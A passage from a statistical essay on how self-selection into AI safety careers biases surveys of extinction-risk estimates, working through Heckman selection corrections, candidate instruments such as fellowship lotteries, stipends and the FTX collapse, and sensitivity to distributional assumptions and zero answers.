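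If ρ is zero, however, the ordinary standard errors are correct in large samples under Heckman's assumptions, so an ordinary significance test on the coefficient of λ is a valid way to check for selection bias. But with a few dozen specialists, the test could easily miss a large bias, so a non-significant coefficient would be a poor reason to skip the correction.

### What maximum likelihood does instead

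Azzalini, Kim and Kim (2018), in *Sample selection models for discrete and other non-Gaussian response variables*, attribute the two-step method partly to the limited computing power of the 1970s. The alternative is maximum likelihood, which estimates β, γ, σ and ρ together by finding the values that make the whole dataset most probable.

Someone who stayed out contributes log(1 − Φ(zγ)), the logarithm of the probability of staying out, just as in the probit. An entrant contributes the logarithm of a product of two terms. The first is the probability density of the entrant's answer in the unselected population,

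φ(r) / σ, where r = (Y1 − xβ) / σ

is the number of standard deviations by which the answer exceeds the average for people with those traits. The second is the probability that someone with that answer would enter:

Φ((zγ + ρr) / √(1 − ρ²)).

The second term shows what a value of ρ means in practice. In the invented example, about 2% of people whose estimate after specialist work would be 4.7% enter the field, compared with 29% of those whose estimate would be 50%. Some readers might find it easier to judge whether that difference is plausible than whether a correlation of 0.6 is.

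Maximum likelihood uses the data more efficiently than the two-step method if the model is right, but it depends on more assumptions. *Models for Sample Selection Bias* (Winship and Mare, 1992) points out that the two-step method needs only two consequences of joint normality, that u is normal and that the mean of ε given u is linear in u. The distribution of ε can otherwise have any shape. Maximum likelihood relies on the full joint distribution, so it is more sensitive to departures from normality, such as a long tail in the answers.

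In Stata's wage example, the choice between maximum likelihood and the two-step method hardly matters. Maximum likelihood gives 4.22 for ρσ and a corrected average wage of about 21.16, while the two-step method gives 4.00 and 21.26. But the manual also includes a simulated dataset of 150 people, with outcomes for 63 of them, on which maximum likelihood gives a ρ of exactly 1. That would mean the unrecorded causes of entry and of the outcome were identical. The data came from a process that satisfied all of the model's assumptions, and according to the manual other random draws from the same process gave no trouble, so this result was due to chance.

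The 2026 survey of safety leaders had 59 published answers, so a correction fitted to a sample of that size could fail in the same way even if every assumption held. The two-step method is more stable, but it can also produce impossible estimates, including correlations above 1. It seems sensible to run both methods. If they disagree substantially, or if either estimates ρ at or beyond its limits, the analyst should not report the corrected average as a finding.

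### What the analyst has to supply

Both estimators require more than the specialists' answers, starting with records on people who did not enter the field. Heckman notes that outside information on the probability of selection can replace these records when they are missing, and a count of the target population gives at least the overall entry rate.

That count affects the correction a good deal. Suppose we observe the entrants' mean of −1.14 and somehow know that ρσ is 0.9. The corrected mean then converts to 2.8% if 1% of the population entered, 4.7% if 5% entered, and 8.3% if 20% entered. The size of the correction therefore depends partly on whether we count mathematicians and security engineers as potential AI safety researchers.

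The second requirement is an instrument, a variable that changes who enters the field but has no other link to their risk estimates. The one-group example shows why. Suppose a survey finds that the entrants have a mean of −1.14 and a standard deviation of 1.25, and we know that 5% entered. These figures fit equally well with a population mean that converts to 24% if ρ is 0, 12% if ρ is 0.3, 4.7% if ρ is 0.6, or 0.5% if ρ is 0.9. Each value of ρ needs a different σ to match the entrants' spread. Everyone has the same λ, so the second-step regression cannot separate ρσλ from the constant. Heckman notes in an appendix that the coefficient on λ cannot be estimated in this case.

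Predicting entry from traits such as age and discipline makes λ vary between people, but if those traits also affect beliefs, their direct effect is hard to separate from their effect through λ. With an instrument, some of the variation in λ is unrelated to x, so ρσ can be estimated by comparing groups that enter at different rates.

Finally, the analyst has to assume a distribution for u. The formula φ/Φ comes from the normal distribution, and a different one would give a different λ for the same entry rate. When 5% enter, the correction depends on the far tail of the distribution, where the data are least useful for choosing its shape.

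## Finding something that changes who joins the field but not what they believe

Suppose a foundation tossed a coin for every computer science graduate and promised that anyone who got heads would earn double the usual salary if they worked in AI safety. More of the heads group would presumably enter the field. The toss would be unrelated to what graduates already believed about AI, and a higher salary seems unlikely to change their estimates of extinction risk. The toss would therefore be a good instrument for field entry. Nobody appears to have run this experiment, so analysts have to look for real events that resemble it.

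### What an instrument has to do

In the two-equation model, an instrument appears in z, the traits that predict entry, but not in x, the traits that predict the risk estimate. This makes sense only if the instrument passes four tests.

The variable has to change the rate of entry appreciably. If 5% of one group and 5.1% of another enter the field, λ is almost the same in both, so comparing the groups reveals very little about ρσ.

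Whatever changes who joins the field must be unrelated to people's prior beliefs and to anything else that affects their estimates of AI risk. A coin toss guarantees this, but living near Berkeley, where many AI safety organisations have offices, does not, because people who worry about AI may move there.

A variable that changes who joins the field must not affect beliefs except through entry, and assigning it at random doesn't guarantee that. *Instrumental Variables* (2014), a review of the method, discusses letters about flu vaccination that were sent to randomly chosen physicians. A letter might also prompt a physician to do other things that affect patients' health, in which case the vaccine would not explain the whole difference between the groups.

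The instrument also must not push anyone out of the field. The selection equation adds the same amount to the propensity S of everyone the instrument reaches, so people can move in only one direction. *Sharp Bounds for the Marginal Treatment Effect with Sample Selection* (2019) credits Vytlacil with showing that a threshold equation of this kind is equivalent to assuming one-way movement. Suppose double pay attracted 70 graduates in every 1,000 but put off 20 who would otherwise have joined. Entry would rise from 5% to 10%, the same as if it had attracted 50 and put off none. But the group of entrants would be different, and λ would not reflect the difference because it depends only on the entry rate.

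### Two groups with different entry rates

In the earlier invented example, the population mean was −3 in log-odds (4.7%), ρσ was 0.9, and 5% of people entered the field. Now add a second group that is identical except that an instrument has raised its entry rate to 10%. The bell curve's height at the 10% cutoff is 0.1755, so λ is 0.1755 / 0.10 = 1.755, compared with 2.063 in the first group. The entrants' means are

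5% group: −3 + 0.9 × 2.063 = −1.144

10% group: −3 + 0.9 × 1.755 = −1.421.

The analyst sees only these two means and the two entry rates. Because the population mean is the same in both groups, subtracting one equation from the other removes it and leaves

ρσ = (−1.144 + 1.421) / (2.063 − 1.755) = 0.277 / 0.308 = 0.90

population mean = −1.144 − 0.90 × 2.063 = −3.00.

The correction recovers 4.7% exactly. Entrants from the 5% group are more worried than those from the 10% group, and the correction uses the size of that difference to infer how strongly worry and entry are correlated.

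Now suppose that the instrument also raises belief directly, by 0.2 in log-odds for everyone in the 10% group. This is a small change, enough to take someone from 4.7% to 5.7%. The second group's entrants now average −1.221, and the same steps give

ρσ = (−1.144 + 1.221) / 0.308 = 0.25

population mean = −1.144 − 0.25 × 2.063 = −1.66.

That converts to 16%, more than three times the true figure. Combining the two steps into one formula shows why the answer changes so much:

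population mean = 6.70 × (mean of the 10% group) − 5.70 × (mean of the 5% group).

The formula multiplies any error in the 10% group's mean by 6.70, so an error of 0.2 becomes 1.34. If the direct effect were 0.28, the two groups of entrants would have the same average, and the analyst would conclude that there was no selection bias and report 24%. A direct effect of 0.4 would give 42%, which is worse than no correction. *Estimating Causal Effects with Observational Data* (2025) also warns that a weak or invalid instrument can produce more bias than an ordinary regression. For comparison, the median answer in Kestin and Soares's Harvard audience moved by 0.85 in a single evening.

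Sampling error grows in the same way. Suppose each group supplies 59 answers, the number published in the 2026 survey of safety leaders. The answers have a standard deviation of about 1.25 in the 5% group and 1.26 in the 10% group. Dividing by the square root of 59 gives standard errors of 0.162 and 0.163 for the two means, so

standard error of the population mean = √((6.70 × 0.163)² + (5.70 × 0.162)²) ≈ 1.43.

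The 95% interval is −3 ± 1.96 × 1.43, or about −5.8 to −0.2, which converts to a range from 0.3% to 45%. This assumes a perfectly valid instrument, exactly known entry rates and no nonresponse. Narrowing the range to between 3% and 8% would take about 1,900 answers per group. MATS, a research fellowship for people entering AI safety, estimated in its retrospective on winter 2023–24 that the whole field had about 500 technical researchers. The field has probably grown since then, but it may still be too small for a survey that size.

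A stronger instrument reduces both problems. The table repeats the calculations with higher entry rates in the second group, keeping 5% in the first.

| Entry rate in the second group | Multiplier on errors in its mean | Recovered figure if the instrument adds 0.2 to belief | 95% interval with 59 answers per group and no violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.7 | 16% | 0.3% to 45% |
| 20% | 3.1 | 8.5% | 1.5% to 14% |
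| 50% | 1.6 | 6.5% | 2.7% to 8.2% |

Few influences could raise entry among all computer science graduates from 5% to 50%, but admission to a fellowship might do so among its applicants. All these figures also rely on a λ calculated from the normal distribution. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Point-identifying semiparametric sample selection models with no excluded variable*, point to methods that recover a population average without that assumption, but these methods need both an exclusion restriction and people who are almost certain to enter the field.

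### When belief is a reason to enter

In the standard wage example, having children can affect whether a woman works without affecting the wage an employer would offer her, because she decides whether to work and the employer sets the wage. In AI safety, the same person estimates the risk and chooses the career, and the estimate is one reason for the choice. Most things that bring people into the field are therefore also related to their beliefs about the risk.

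Recruitment often works by persuasion. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from a careers organisation, says that many people already worry about AI and that part of the recruiter's task is to present the arguments well. Practical help with joining the field tends to expose people to the same arguments, since a free office or a funded summer usually comes with colleagues who work on AI risk.

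One can reasonably defend such instruments because the exclusion restriction concerns only Y1, the estimate after specialist work. Someone who first heard the arguments in a student reading group might reach the same view after five years in the field as someone who first heard them on the job. If so, the reading group changed Y0 but not Y1 and did not violate the restriction.

That may be true of some people, but it doesn't solve the whole problem. Persuasion has more effect on people who find the arguments convincing, who would probably also have a high Y1. A group that recruits by persuasion therefore raises S most for the people who would end up most worried, but the model assumes it raises everyone's S equally. The recruits would be more worried than the model predicts, so the correction would remove too little of the specialists' extra worry and the recovered population mean would be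 too high, just as it was when the instrument raised belief by 0.2.

### University groups and courses

Student groups seem to have a large effect on careers. Asya's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports a 2023 survey by Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work. The 329 respondents, who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, named the four most important influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group, which was the most common answer. However, people may misjudge what influenced them, and the survey doesn't show how many group members went into other careers.

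A bigger concern is that groups tend to start where students are already interested. For example, one woman whose career Asya describes discovered effective altruism at school, then founded a group at her university. Beliefs also vary by region. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* found in the 2022 ESPAI data that researchers with undergraduate degrees from North America gave higher probabilities of an extremely bad outcome from AI than those with degrees from Europe or Asia. A worldwide comparison of universities with and without AI safety groups could therefore measure differences between continents.

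It would be better to compare students at the same university shortly before and after a group started, ideally where the timing depended on something arbitrary, such as when an organiser happened to arrive. This might control for students' prior beliefs, but not for the group persuading them. One student in Asya's collection joined a reading group run by Harvard's AI safety group, made most of his close friends there and became increasingly convinced that the problem was urgent. Another went to events run by Oxford's effective altruism group, argued with friends there who cared about AI safety, and became interested in AI safety as a result.

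Courses are even more likely to change beliefs because their purpose is to teach the arguments. They also attract people who are already interested, as a former organiser of one widely taken course has acknowledged. A lottery for places would make the students who got in comparable with those who didn't, but the winners would still have spent weeks reading the case for AI risk.

### Pay and grants

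Money is more promising because paying people doesn't expose them to arguments about AI. MATS provides the most useful evidence on how much pay matters. For the winter of 2023–24, it cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour. Surveyed alumni had said that they would have come for $13.50 an hour on average, and 35% would have come for nothing. Their answers imply that the cut would have deterred only about 15% of them. In MATS's later survey, 30% of the 72 alumni who replied said that they would have taken part without a stipend.

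These surveys probably understate the effect of pay. MATS points out that they miss anyone who didn't come because the earlier stipend was too low, and that alumni know how valuable the programme turned out to be. But people who worry a lot about AI may be willing to work on it for little money, which would make pay a weak instrument among them.

The stipend cut also fails the requirement that an instrument push nobody out. The savings paid for about 18 more scholars, but MATS heard of one person who would have applied if the stipend had been higher. A cleaner design would hold the number of places fixed and vary the stipend at random.

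Pay might still affect beliefs a little. One alumnus saw the stipend as a sign that the programme was serious, and people with well-paid jobs in AI safety have an incentive to believe that the risk is real. But these effects are probably much smaller than a course's. Changes in pay over time are less useful than random differences in pay, because AI salaries may rise while rapid progress is also changing what people think about the risk.

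Individual grants are worse instruments than general pay rates because funders choose whom to support, and those who give money to reduce AI risk probably prefer applicants who take the risk seriously. To use grants as an instrument, an analyst would need funding that started or stopped for reasons unrelated to the recipients.

### The collapse of FTX

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 for reasons unrelated to AI risk. Its grant-making arm, the FTX Future Fund, had started only that February (*An overview of the AI safety funding situation*). Longterm Wiki's *FTX Future Fund*, a machine-written reference page, reports that the fund gave out $132 million in its first four months, including about $32 million for AI safety research, and that about $160 million in promised grants across all causes were never paid. These figures need checking against grant records,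 but the fund was clearly large by the field's standards. Another major funder, SFF, spent about $7 million on AI safety in all of 2022.

Other funders may have replaced part of the money, which would have made the collapse less damaging to entry into the field. SFF, for example, spent about $13 million on AI safety in its first funding round of 2023 alone. These totals don't measure how many people left the field, or never joined, because a grant fell through.

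The timing is also a serious problem, because OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month. 80,000 Hours attributes part of the field's growth to the surge of interest that advanced language models produced. People who entered in 2023 had seen much more capable AI than those who entered in early 2022, so their risk estimates could differ because of what they had seen rather than how they were selected.

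Comparing people within the same months would avoid this. An analyst could follow people promised grants by the Future Fund and similar people promised grants by other funders. But the Future Fund may have favoured different kinds of applicants than other funders did. The scandal could also have changed beliefs directly, since FTX's founder was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, and some people may have lost trust in the movement's views on AI as well as its finances. Many of those who lost grants had also already entered the field, so the comparison would show more about who stays than about who joins.

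### Visa rules

For years, the United States has used a lottery to help ration H-1B visas, which let employers hire skilled foreign workers. The lottery makes winners and losers comparable in prior belief if the analyst compares people who had the same chance of winning. Ordinary changes in visa policy don't ensure this, because other things change in the same year.

However, besides changing someone's chance of entering AI safety, a visa can determine which country they live in, who employs them and who they spend time with. *Estimating Causal Effects with Observational Data* advises that an instrument with less specific effects is less likely to satisfy the exclusion restriction, and gives rainfall, a popular instrument in economics, as an example. An engineer who wins a visa and moves to San Francisco may hear a lot about AI risk even if their job has nothing to do with it.

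A visa refusal also doesn't necessarily keep a researcher out of the field, since they could do similar work in London or remotely. The lottery may therefore have little effect on whether people enter the field but a large effect on their surroundings, which is the opposite of what an instrument needs. It also includes only people whom an American employer has already chosen to sponsor.

### Admission to a fellowship

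Many people try to enter AI safety through fellowships, and most get turned down. Comparing everyone a fellowship admits with everyone it rejects would not work, because admission depends partly on belief. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* analyses about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 programme. Applicants had to rank AI risks, and MATS scored each ranking by how closely it matched a reference order. Mentors later put 15.1% of the top-scoring fifth on their lists of preferred candidates, compared with 3.8% of the bottom fifth. The score measures agreement with the programme about which risks matter, though not anyone's estimate of extinction risk.

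A lottery for programme places would solve this problem. A programme could admit its strongest applicants outright and draw lots among the next hundred for fifty places. Some of the losers would enter the field by another route, presumably the most determined. If they were more worried about AI risk than the winners who entered, that would be evidence of a positive selection correlation. Such lotteries have worked in other fields. *STEM Summer Programs for Underrepresented Youth Increase STEM Degrees* (Cohodes, Ho and Robles, 2022) reports a randomised trial of summer programmes for high-school students at an elite technical institution, which found that the programmes raised the number of science and engineering degrees.

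AI safety programmes have not published anything similar. *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, a 2026 audit of 17 programmes, found that none had published a randomised comparison or a follow-up of rejected applicants. When a commenter suggested randomising one round of MATS, Ryan Kidd, who co-leads the programme, replied that advanced AI might be only a few years away and that every cohort counts. Randomising would do some harm, but not much if the programme drew lots only among applicants it could barely tell apart.

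The audit recommends using score cutoffs, which don't require a lottery. If a programme admits everyone who scores at least 70, applicants who scored 69 and 71 are probably very similar, so comparing them is close to running a randomised experiment. Each programme in the audit already has numerical scores and contact details for the people it rejected.

MATS's 2026 figures show that offers among finalists don't always follow a score cutoff. For its empirical track, MATS combined scores for research, technical and soft skills and sent about 600 people to a final stage, where mentors ranked them. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* divides these finalists into tenths by score. Offers went to 19% of the bottom tenth, 7% of the second, 30% of the third and 2% of the fourth, rising unevenly to 38% of the top tenth.

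The cutoff for reaching the final stage is a better candidate, because the combined score doesn't include the ranking of AI risks. But it affected few people. The 117 people in the bottom fifth received about 15 offers. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes applicants who advanced outside the normal scoring rule, and some of those 15 offers may have gone to them. Analysts would probably have to pool several programmes and years to learn anything.

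Admission to a fellowship may not change who enters the field much either. The audit suggests that people who would do a fellowship unpaid are the most likely to enter the field anyway. A fellowship also exposes people intensively to the field's thinking. One MATS alumnus said that the most valuable part was rapidly absorbing how experienced researchers saw the world. If that influence lasts, even fellows chosen by lottery will have a different Y1 from people who enter by other routes.

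Lotteries and cutoffs also act only on applicants, who are already self-selected, and no redesign of admissions can change that. Among the 1,000 invented graduates, even a perfect lottery could recover only the average for the 95 who considered AI safety.

To recover the average for all 1,000, researchers would need a second instrument that affects who applies and passes the same four tests. They could email a random half of computer science graduates the application deadline, stipend and location, with no arguments about risk. This seems better than most of the natural candidates, although a single email might not persuade many people to apply.

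### Which violations the data can reveal

An analyst with records on people who stayed out of the field can check whether the instrument changed entry. The analyst can also partly check whether it is unrelated to prior belief. If graduates answered a question about AI risk before the coin toss, the heads and tails groups should have given similar answers on average. A large difference would suggest that the instrument is related to prior belief. Similar answers make this less likely, but the groups could still differ in unrecorded traits unless a lottery formed them.

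*Estimating Causal Effects with Observational Data* recommends placebo tests on people whose outcome the instrument should not affect. For a new university group, these might be students who had already accepted jobs elsewhere when the group started. If the group raised their risk estimates anyway, it affects beliefs in some way other than by changing careers. But these students never did specialist work, so the test only measures Y0, the estimate people give without that experience. It can't show whether the group's influence would have survived five years in the field.

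The specialists' answers can also be used to check the assumptions. If the instrument changes nobody's Y1 and pushes nobody out of the field, everyone who would enter at the 5% rate would also enter at the 10% rate and give the same answer. The 10% group should then have at least as many specialists per 1,000 people as the 5% group in every range of answers. Suppose that 8 in every 1,000 people in the 5% group are specialists who put the risk above 50%, but only 5 in every 1,000 people in the 10% group are. If the samples are large enough to rule out chance, at least one assumption must be false.

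An invalid instrument can pass this check. In the two-group example, adding 0.2 to belief multiplied the recovered figure by more than three, but the 10% group still has more specialists than the 5% group at every level of worry, so the check can't detect the violation even with unlimited data. *Necessary and Probably Sufficient Test for Finding Valid Instrumental Variables* (2018) found in simulations that a related test became less effective as the instrument grew stronger, although analysts otherwise want a strong instrument.

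Comparing more than two groups provides a partial check on the model. With two groups, the model has two unknowns, the population mean and ρσ, so it fits any pair of averages perfectly, even if it is wrong. If the model is right, entrants from a third group with 20% entry should average −3 + 0.9 × 1.40 = −1.74. If their average were far from that, the analyst would know that something had failed.

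But suppose the instrument raises belief by 0.2 in the 10% group and by 0.43 in the 20% group. The three averages then fit the model perfectly, and the model still gives 16%. An influence that persuades more people as it recruits more people could easily produce roughly this pattern.

Researchers therefore have to justify the most important assumption from knowledge of how the instrument works. In *Assessing Selection Bias in Regression Coefficients Estimated from Non-Probability Samples*, West, Little and colleagues (2020) describe the exclusions required by Heckman's model as unverifiable and propose other methods for when they are not warranted. Credible instruments are scarce in economics too, as *Lee Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection* (2024) notes. For nonresponse, a survey team can create an instrument by randomising payments or reminders. For field entry, randomly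 varying pay and deadline emails look like the best options, but someone would have to run those experiments and wait years for the participants to become specialists.

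## What the assumed shape of beliefs does to the answer

An analyst without an instrument can still fit Heckman's model, and the software will usually print a corrected average, but that average then depends on the assumption of joint normality. *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the Future of Telecommuting in the United States* (2022), which fits a related model to data on working from home, warns that such results may not hold if the assumption is wrong.

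### Why λ is hard to separate from age

Suppose that age is the only trait on record, and that 2% of the youngest graduates, 5% of a middle group and 10% of the oldest go into AI safety. Age could affect beliefs directly, so it belongs in both equations and can't serve as an instrument. If young specialists are more worried than old ones, age may have a direct effect on belief, which the outcome equation assumes is linear, or young specialists may be more strongly selected, which the term ρσλ measures. The analyst can tell these explanations apart only if λ is not linear in age.

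Unfortunately, λ falls almost on a straight line across the three age groups. It is 2.421 in the youngest group, 2.063 in the middle group and 1.755 in the oldest, and a straight line from the first value to the last passes the middle group at 2.068. The whole estimate of ρσ therefore depends on a gap of less than 0.006. If ρσ is 0.9, the middle group's specialists average only 0.005 log-odds below the line through the other two groups.

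No realistic survey could detect that. With 59 specialists from each group, each average has a standard error of about 0.16, but without an instrument the standard error of ρσ is about 36. Reducing that to half the true value of ρσ would take roughly 370,000 specialists per group. If age had no direct effect on belief, it could serve as an instrument, and the standard error of ρσ with 59 specialists per group would be 0.35.

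Statisticians call this problem collinearity. *Copula based generalized additive models with non-random sample selection* (2015) notes that λ is often roughly linear over most of the range that occurs in practice. Pan and Zhang (2024), in *Locally robust semiparametric estimation of sample selection models without exclusion restrictions*, add that the data contain little information about selection when the propensity to enter varies little between people. Even wide variation doesn't help much in a small survey. If entry rates ranged from 1% in the youngest group to 50% in the oldest, the standard error of ρσ would still be about 2.7, three times the true value of ρσ.

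### How the problem appears in the output

The most obvious symptom of collinearity is a huge standard error on λ. A direct check is to regress λ on the other traits among the entrants. In the age example, a straight line accounts for 99.99% of the variation in λ. Puhani (2000), in *The Heckman Correction for Sample Selection and Its Critique*, reviewed simulation studies of the method and strongly recommends checking for collinearity before choosing an estimator. When it is severe, Puhani advises that an ordinary regression on the observed answers is the most robust of the simple methods, but this leaves an estimate of the population average uncorrected for self-selection.

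Another symptom is an estimate of ρ at or beyond 1 or −1. The two-step estimate of ρσ has a standard error of 36, while σ is 1.5 in these examples, so the estimate will nearly always be larger in size than σ, which implies a ρ beyond 1 or −1. Maximum likelihood will often stop at 1 or −1.

A small change to the model can also reverse the results. Suppose the true effect of age on belief is slightly curved, so that the middle group is 0.01 log-odds more worried than a straight line implies, which is the difference between 4.74% and 4.79%. The estimate of ρσ would change from 0.9 to −0.9, and the correction would raise the specialists' average instead of lowering it. If the analyst added the square of age to the outcome equation, the three groups would contain no information about selection.

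Significance tests don't solve this. In simulations for *On testing sample selection bias under the multicollinearity problem*, Yamagata and Orme (2005) found that the usual t-test can be unreliable when collinearity is severe, and that non-normally distributed answers can cause maximum likelihood estimates to indicate severe selection bias.

The one-group example shows how this can happen. Its entrants' answers fit a population average of 4.7% if ρ is 0.6, or 0.5% if ρ is 0.9. Maximum likelihood estimation distinguishes between such values mainly by the skewness, or lopsidedness, of the answers. Azzalini and colleagues explain that selection of this kind skews a bell curve. But the skewness is only 0.03 if ρ is 0.6 and 0.33 if ρ is 0.9.

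Fifty-nine answers drawn from a symmetric bell curve would typically have a skewness of about 0.3 in either direction by chance. A skewness of 0.33 would give a corrected average of 0.5%, and one of −0.33 about 96%. Anything else that makes the answers lopsided, such as a few people who put the risk at 99%, would shift the corrected average in the same way.

### Zeros and round numbers

Answers about AI risk are not normally distributed. They can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, and people prefer round numbers. In the 2022 round of ESPAI, the median respondent put the probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%, while 25% of respondents answered 0% and 48% answered 10% or more. If another 3% of respondents had answered 10% instead of 5%, the median would have doubled to 10%.

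Converting answers to log-odds removes the limits at 0% and 100% but magnifies rounding among the low answers. The step from 1% to 5% is 1.65 in log-odds, while the step from 50% to 55% is 0.20. Because an answer of 0% has no finite log-odds, the analyst has to drop it or replace it with a small positive number.

This choice can matter more than anything else in the analysis. Suppose that 25 out of 100 respondents answer 0% and that the other 75 have an average log-odds of −2:

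| What the analyst does with the 0% answers | Mean log-odds | Converted to a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Drops them | −2.00 | 11.9% |
| Replaces them with 0.5% | −2.82 | 5.6% |
| Replaces them with 0.1% | −3.23 | 3.8% |
| Replaces them with 0.01% | −3.80 | 2.2% |
| Replaces them with 1 in a million | −4.95 | 0.7% |

AI Impacts notes that many answers of 0% and 1% may stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but that this makes no difference to the median and almost none to the mean percentage, which is a good reason to report those two figures. A Heckman model applied to log-odds instead estimates the mean log-odds, which is very sensitive to what people meant by 0%. Replacing 0% with a tiny value also creates a long lower tail, which can lead maximum likelihood to produce a spurious negative estimate of ρ. The analyst might then conclude that worried people avoid the survey, when the only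 evidence for this is the value substituted for 0%.

A better approach is to treat each answer as a range. For example, 0% could mean anything below 0.5%, and 5% anything from 2.5% to 7.5%. Maximum likelihood can use the probability of each range instead of the density at a single point, so the analyst doesn't have to invent a value for the zeros. But the assumed bell curve then determines how far below 0.5% the zeros lie. If some respondents really think extinction from AI is impossible, no bell curve in log-odds describes them.

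Answers of 0% are a bigger problem for surveys of AI researchers in general than for surveys of specialists. None of the 59 safety leaders answered below 5%. But even a few zeros could matter, because a correction for field entry magnifies small errors. In the two-group example, suppose that 1% of the specialists in the 5% group and 2% of those in the 10% group had answered 0%. If the analyst entered these answers as 0.01% instead of 0.5%, the corrected average would fall from 4.7% to about 3.6%.

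### Asking for "1 in X"

The format of the question can change low estimates far more than rounding does. Karger and colleagues (2023), in their report on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, also describe a survey of 912 college graduates. When asked for a percentage, the median respondent put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 5%, and of extinction caused by AI at 2%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then filled in the X in "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

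The estimate for AI fell by 13.3 in log-odds, while the gap between ESPAI's median of 5% and the safety leaders' 25% is 1.85. If the format affected experts a fifth as strongly as it affected these graduates, their estimates would shift by more than the whole gap that the selection correction is supposed to explain.

We have good reason to doubt that experts would respond that strongly. The follow-up changed the examples as well as the format, and someone who has just read about lightning deaths may anchor on very small numbers. AI Impacts argues that a person who believed the risk was 0.0001% and wanted to give a whole number would answer 0% or 1%, not 5%. It also notes that ESPAI respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents. If 5% were usually a careless way of saying "almost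 never", we would expect the respondents who had thought more to give lower estimates.

These arguments make it unlikely that ESPAI's median is wrong by a factor of a million. They are weaker for the lowest answers, which affect the mean log-odds most. A sceptic who writes 1% when asked for a percentage might write "1 in 100,000" when asked for a "1 in X" answer, while a safety researcher who says 25% would probably say "1 in 4". The choice of format could then change the shape of the whole distribution, so that a normal distribution that fitted the percentages would not fit the "1 in X" answers. A survey team could test this by randomly assigning half of its respondents to each format, without giving example answers.

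### Guessing the beliefs of people who never enter

Even with a perfect instrument and no zeros, the population estimate still depends on the assumed shape of beliefs. In the two-group example, an instrument raised entry from 5% to 10%, and the entrants' averages were −1.144 and −1.421. The people whom the instrument brought in make up half of the entrants in the 10% group, so their average is 2 × (−1.421) + 1.144 = −1.698, or 15.5%. The data can't show the average for the other 90% of the population, who stayed out in both groups, because no survey of specialists can include their answers.

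To get a population average, the analyst has to assume how belief changes as people become more reluctant to enter. If the whole population is ranked from keenest to most reluctant, the normal model implies that belief falls quickly among the keenest people and more slowly in the middle. This model gives a population average of 4.7%.

Suppose instead that belief, in log-odds, falls along a straight line from the keenest person to the most reluctant. If a is the belief of the keenest person and b is the total fall, then entrants in a group with entry rate p average a − bp/2. The two groups give

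a − 0.025b = −1.144

a − 0.05b = −1.421.

Subtracting one from the other gives b = 11.08, and so a = −0.867. The population average is a − b/2 = −6.41, which converts to about 0.2%. The straight line and the normal curve fit the two observed averages equally well, but their estimates for the population differ by a factor of almost 30.

The table adds two shapes that also fit both averages exactly. In one, the people who stayed out have the same average belief as those the instrument brought in. The other uses a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell curve with much heavier tails than the normal.

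| Assumed shape | Entrants' average if 20% entered | Entrants' average if 90% entered | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief stops falling after the first 10% | 17.4% | 15.9% | 16% |
| Student-t, three degrees of freedom | 16.0% | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| Normal | 14.9% | 5.6% | 4.7% |
| Belief falls in a straight line | 12.2% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

A third group with 20% entry would help only a little in choosing between the normal and Student-t models. Their predicted averages for that group differ by 0.08 in log-odds, which is half the standard error from 59 answers. A group with 90% entry would easily distinguish the two models, because nearly everyone's answers would be in the data.

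For this reason, econometricians who avoid assuming a shape need some people whose probability of participation is close to one. This approach is called identification at infinity because, in theory, the propensity to participate has to grow without limit. Selection bias shrinks to zero as the probability of participation approaches one, so these people's answers show the level of belief directly. Pan and Zhang explain that the resulting estimates improve unusually slowly as the sample grows. Quadrupling the number of answers halves the standard error of an ordinary average, but it reduces the standard error of these estimates by less, since only people near the limit are informative.

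A group of people who almost always enter the field is useful here only if their high rate of entry comes from something unrelated to belief, such as an enormous salary offered at random. Few such groups exist. Someone who founded a university AI safety group and spent two summers on safety fellowships might be almost certain to enter, but those are signs of strong prior concern, so that person's beliefs would be poor evidence of what other graduates believe.

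The effects of traits are easier to recover than the population average. Suppose mathematicians and security engineers each had a 5% chance of entering the field. If the selection bias depends only on that chance, it is the same for both groups. Subtracting one group's average from the other's then removes the bias and leaves the effect of being a mathematician rather than a security engineer. But the subtraction also removes the level of belief the two groups share, which is what a survey of AI risk is usually meant to measure.

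### Models that drop the normal distribution

Econometricians have proposed several alternatives to joint normality. Some substitute another shape, while others manage without one but recover only the effects of traits.

| Method | What replaces joint normality | Does it recover the population average? |
|---|---|---|
| Student-t model | A joint Student-t distribution whose tails the data help to determine | Yes, if that shape is right |
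| Copula model | A chosen distribution for each equation, and a chosen form of dependence between them | Yes, if all the choices are right |
| Azzalini and colleagues | A chosen distribution of answers, and a chosen formula for how the chance of being observed depends on the answer | Yes, if both are right |
| Kim and Lee; Pan and Zhang | Traits affect belief in a straight line but affect entry in a more complicated way | No, only the effects of traits |

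The Student-t model adds one parameter, the degrees of freedom, which is low when extreme values are common (heavy tails). As it increases, the model approaches the normal one. Ding fitted both models to three datasets and found heavy tails in all of them. The table gives the estimates of ρ with their 95% intervals.

| Data | ρ in the normal model | ρ in the Student-t model |
|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | −0.13 (−0.40 to 0.16) | −0.32 (−0.53 to −0.08) |
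| Married women's wages | 0.03 (−0.26 to 0.32) | −0.38 (−0.63 to −0.06) |
| HIV tests among men in Zambia | −0.59 (−0.86 to 0.13) | −0.97 (−1.00 to −0.74) |

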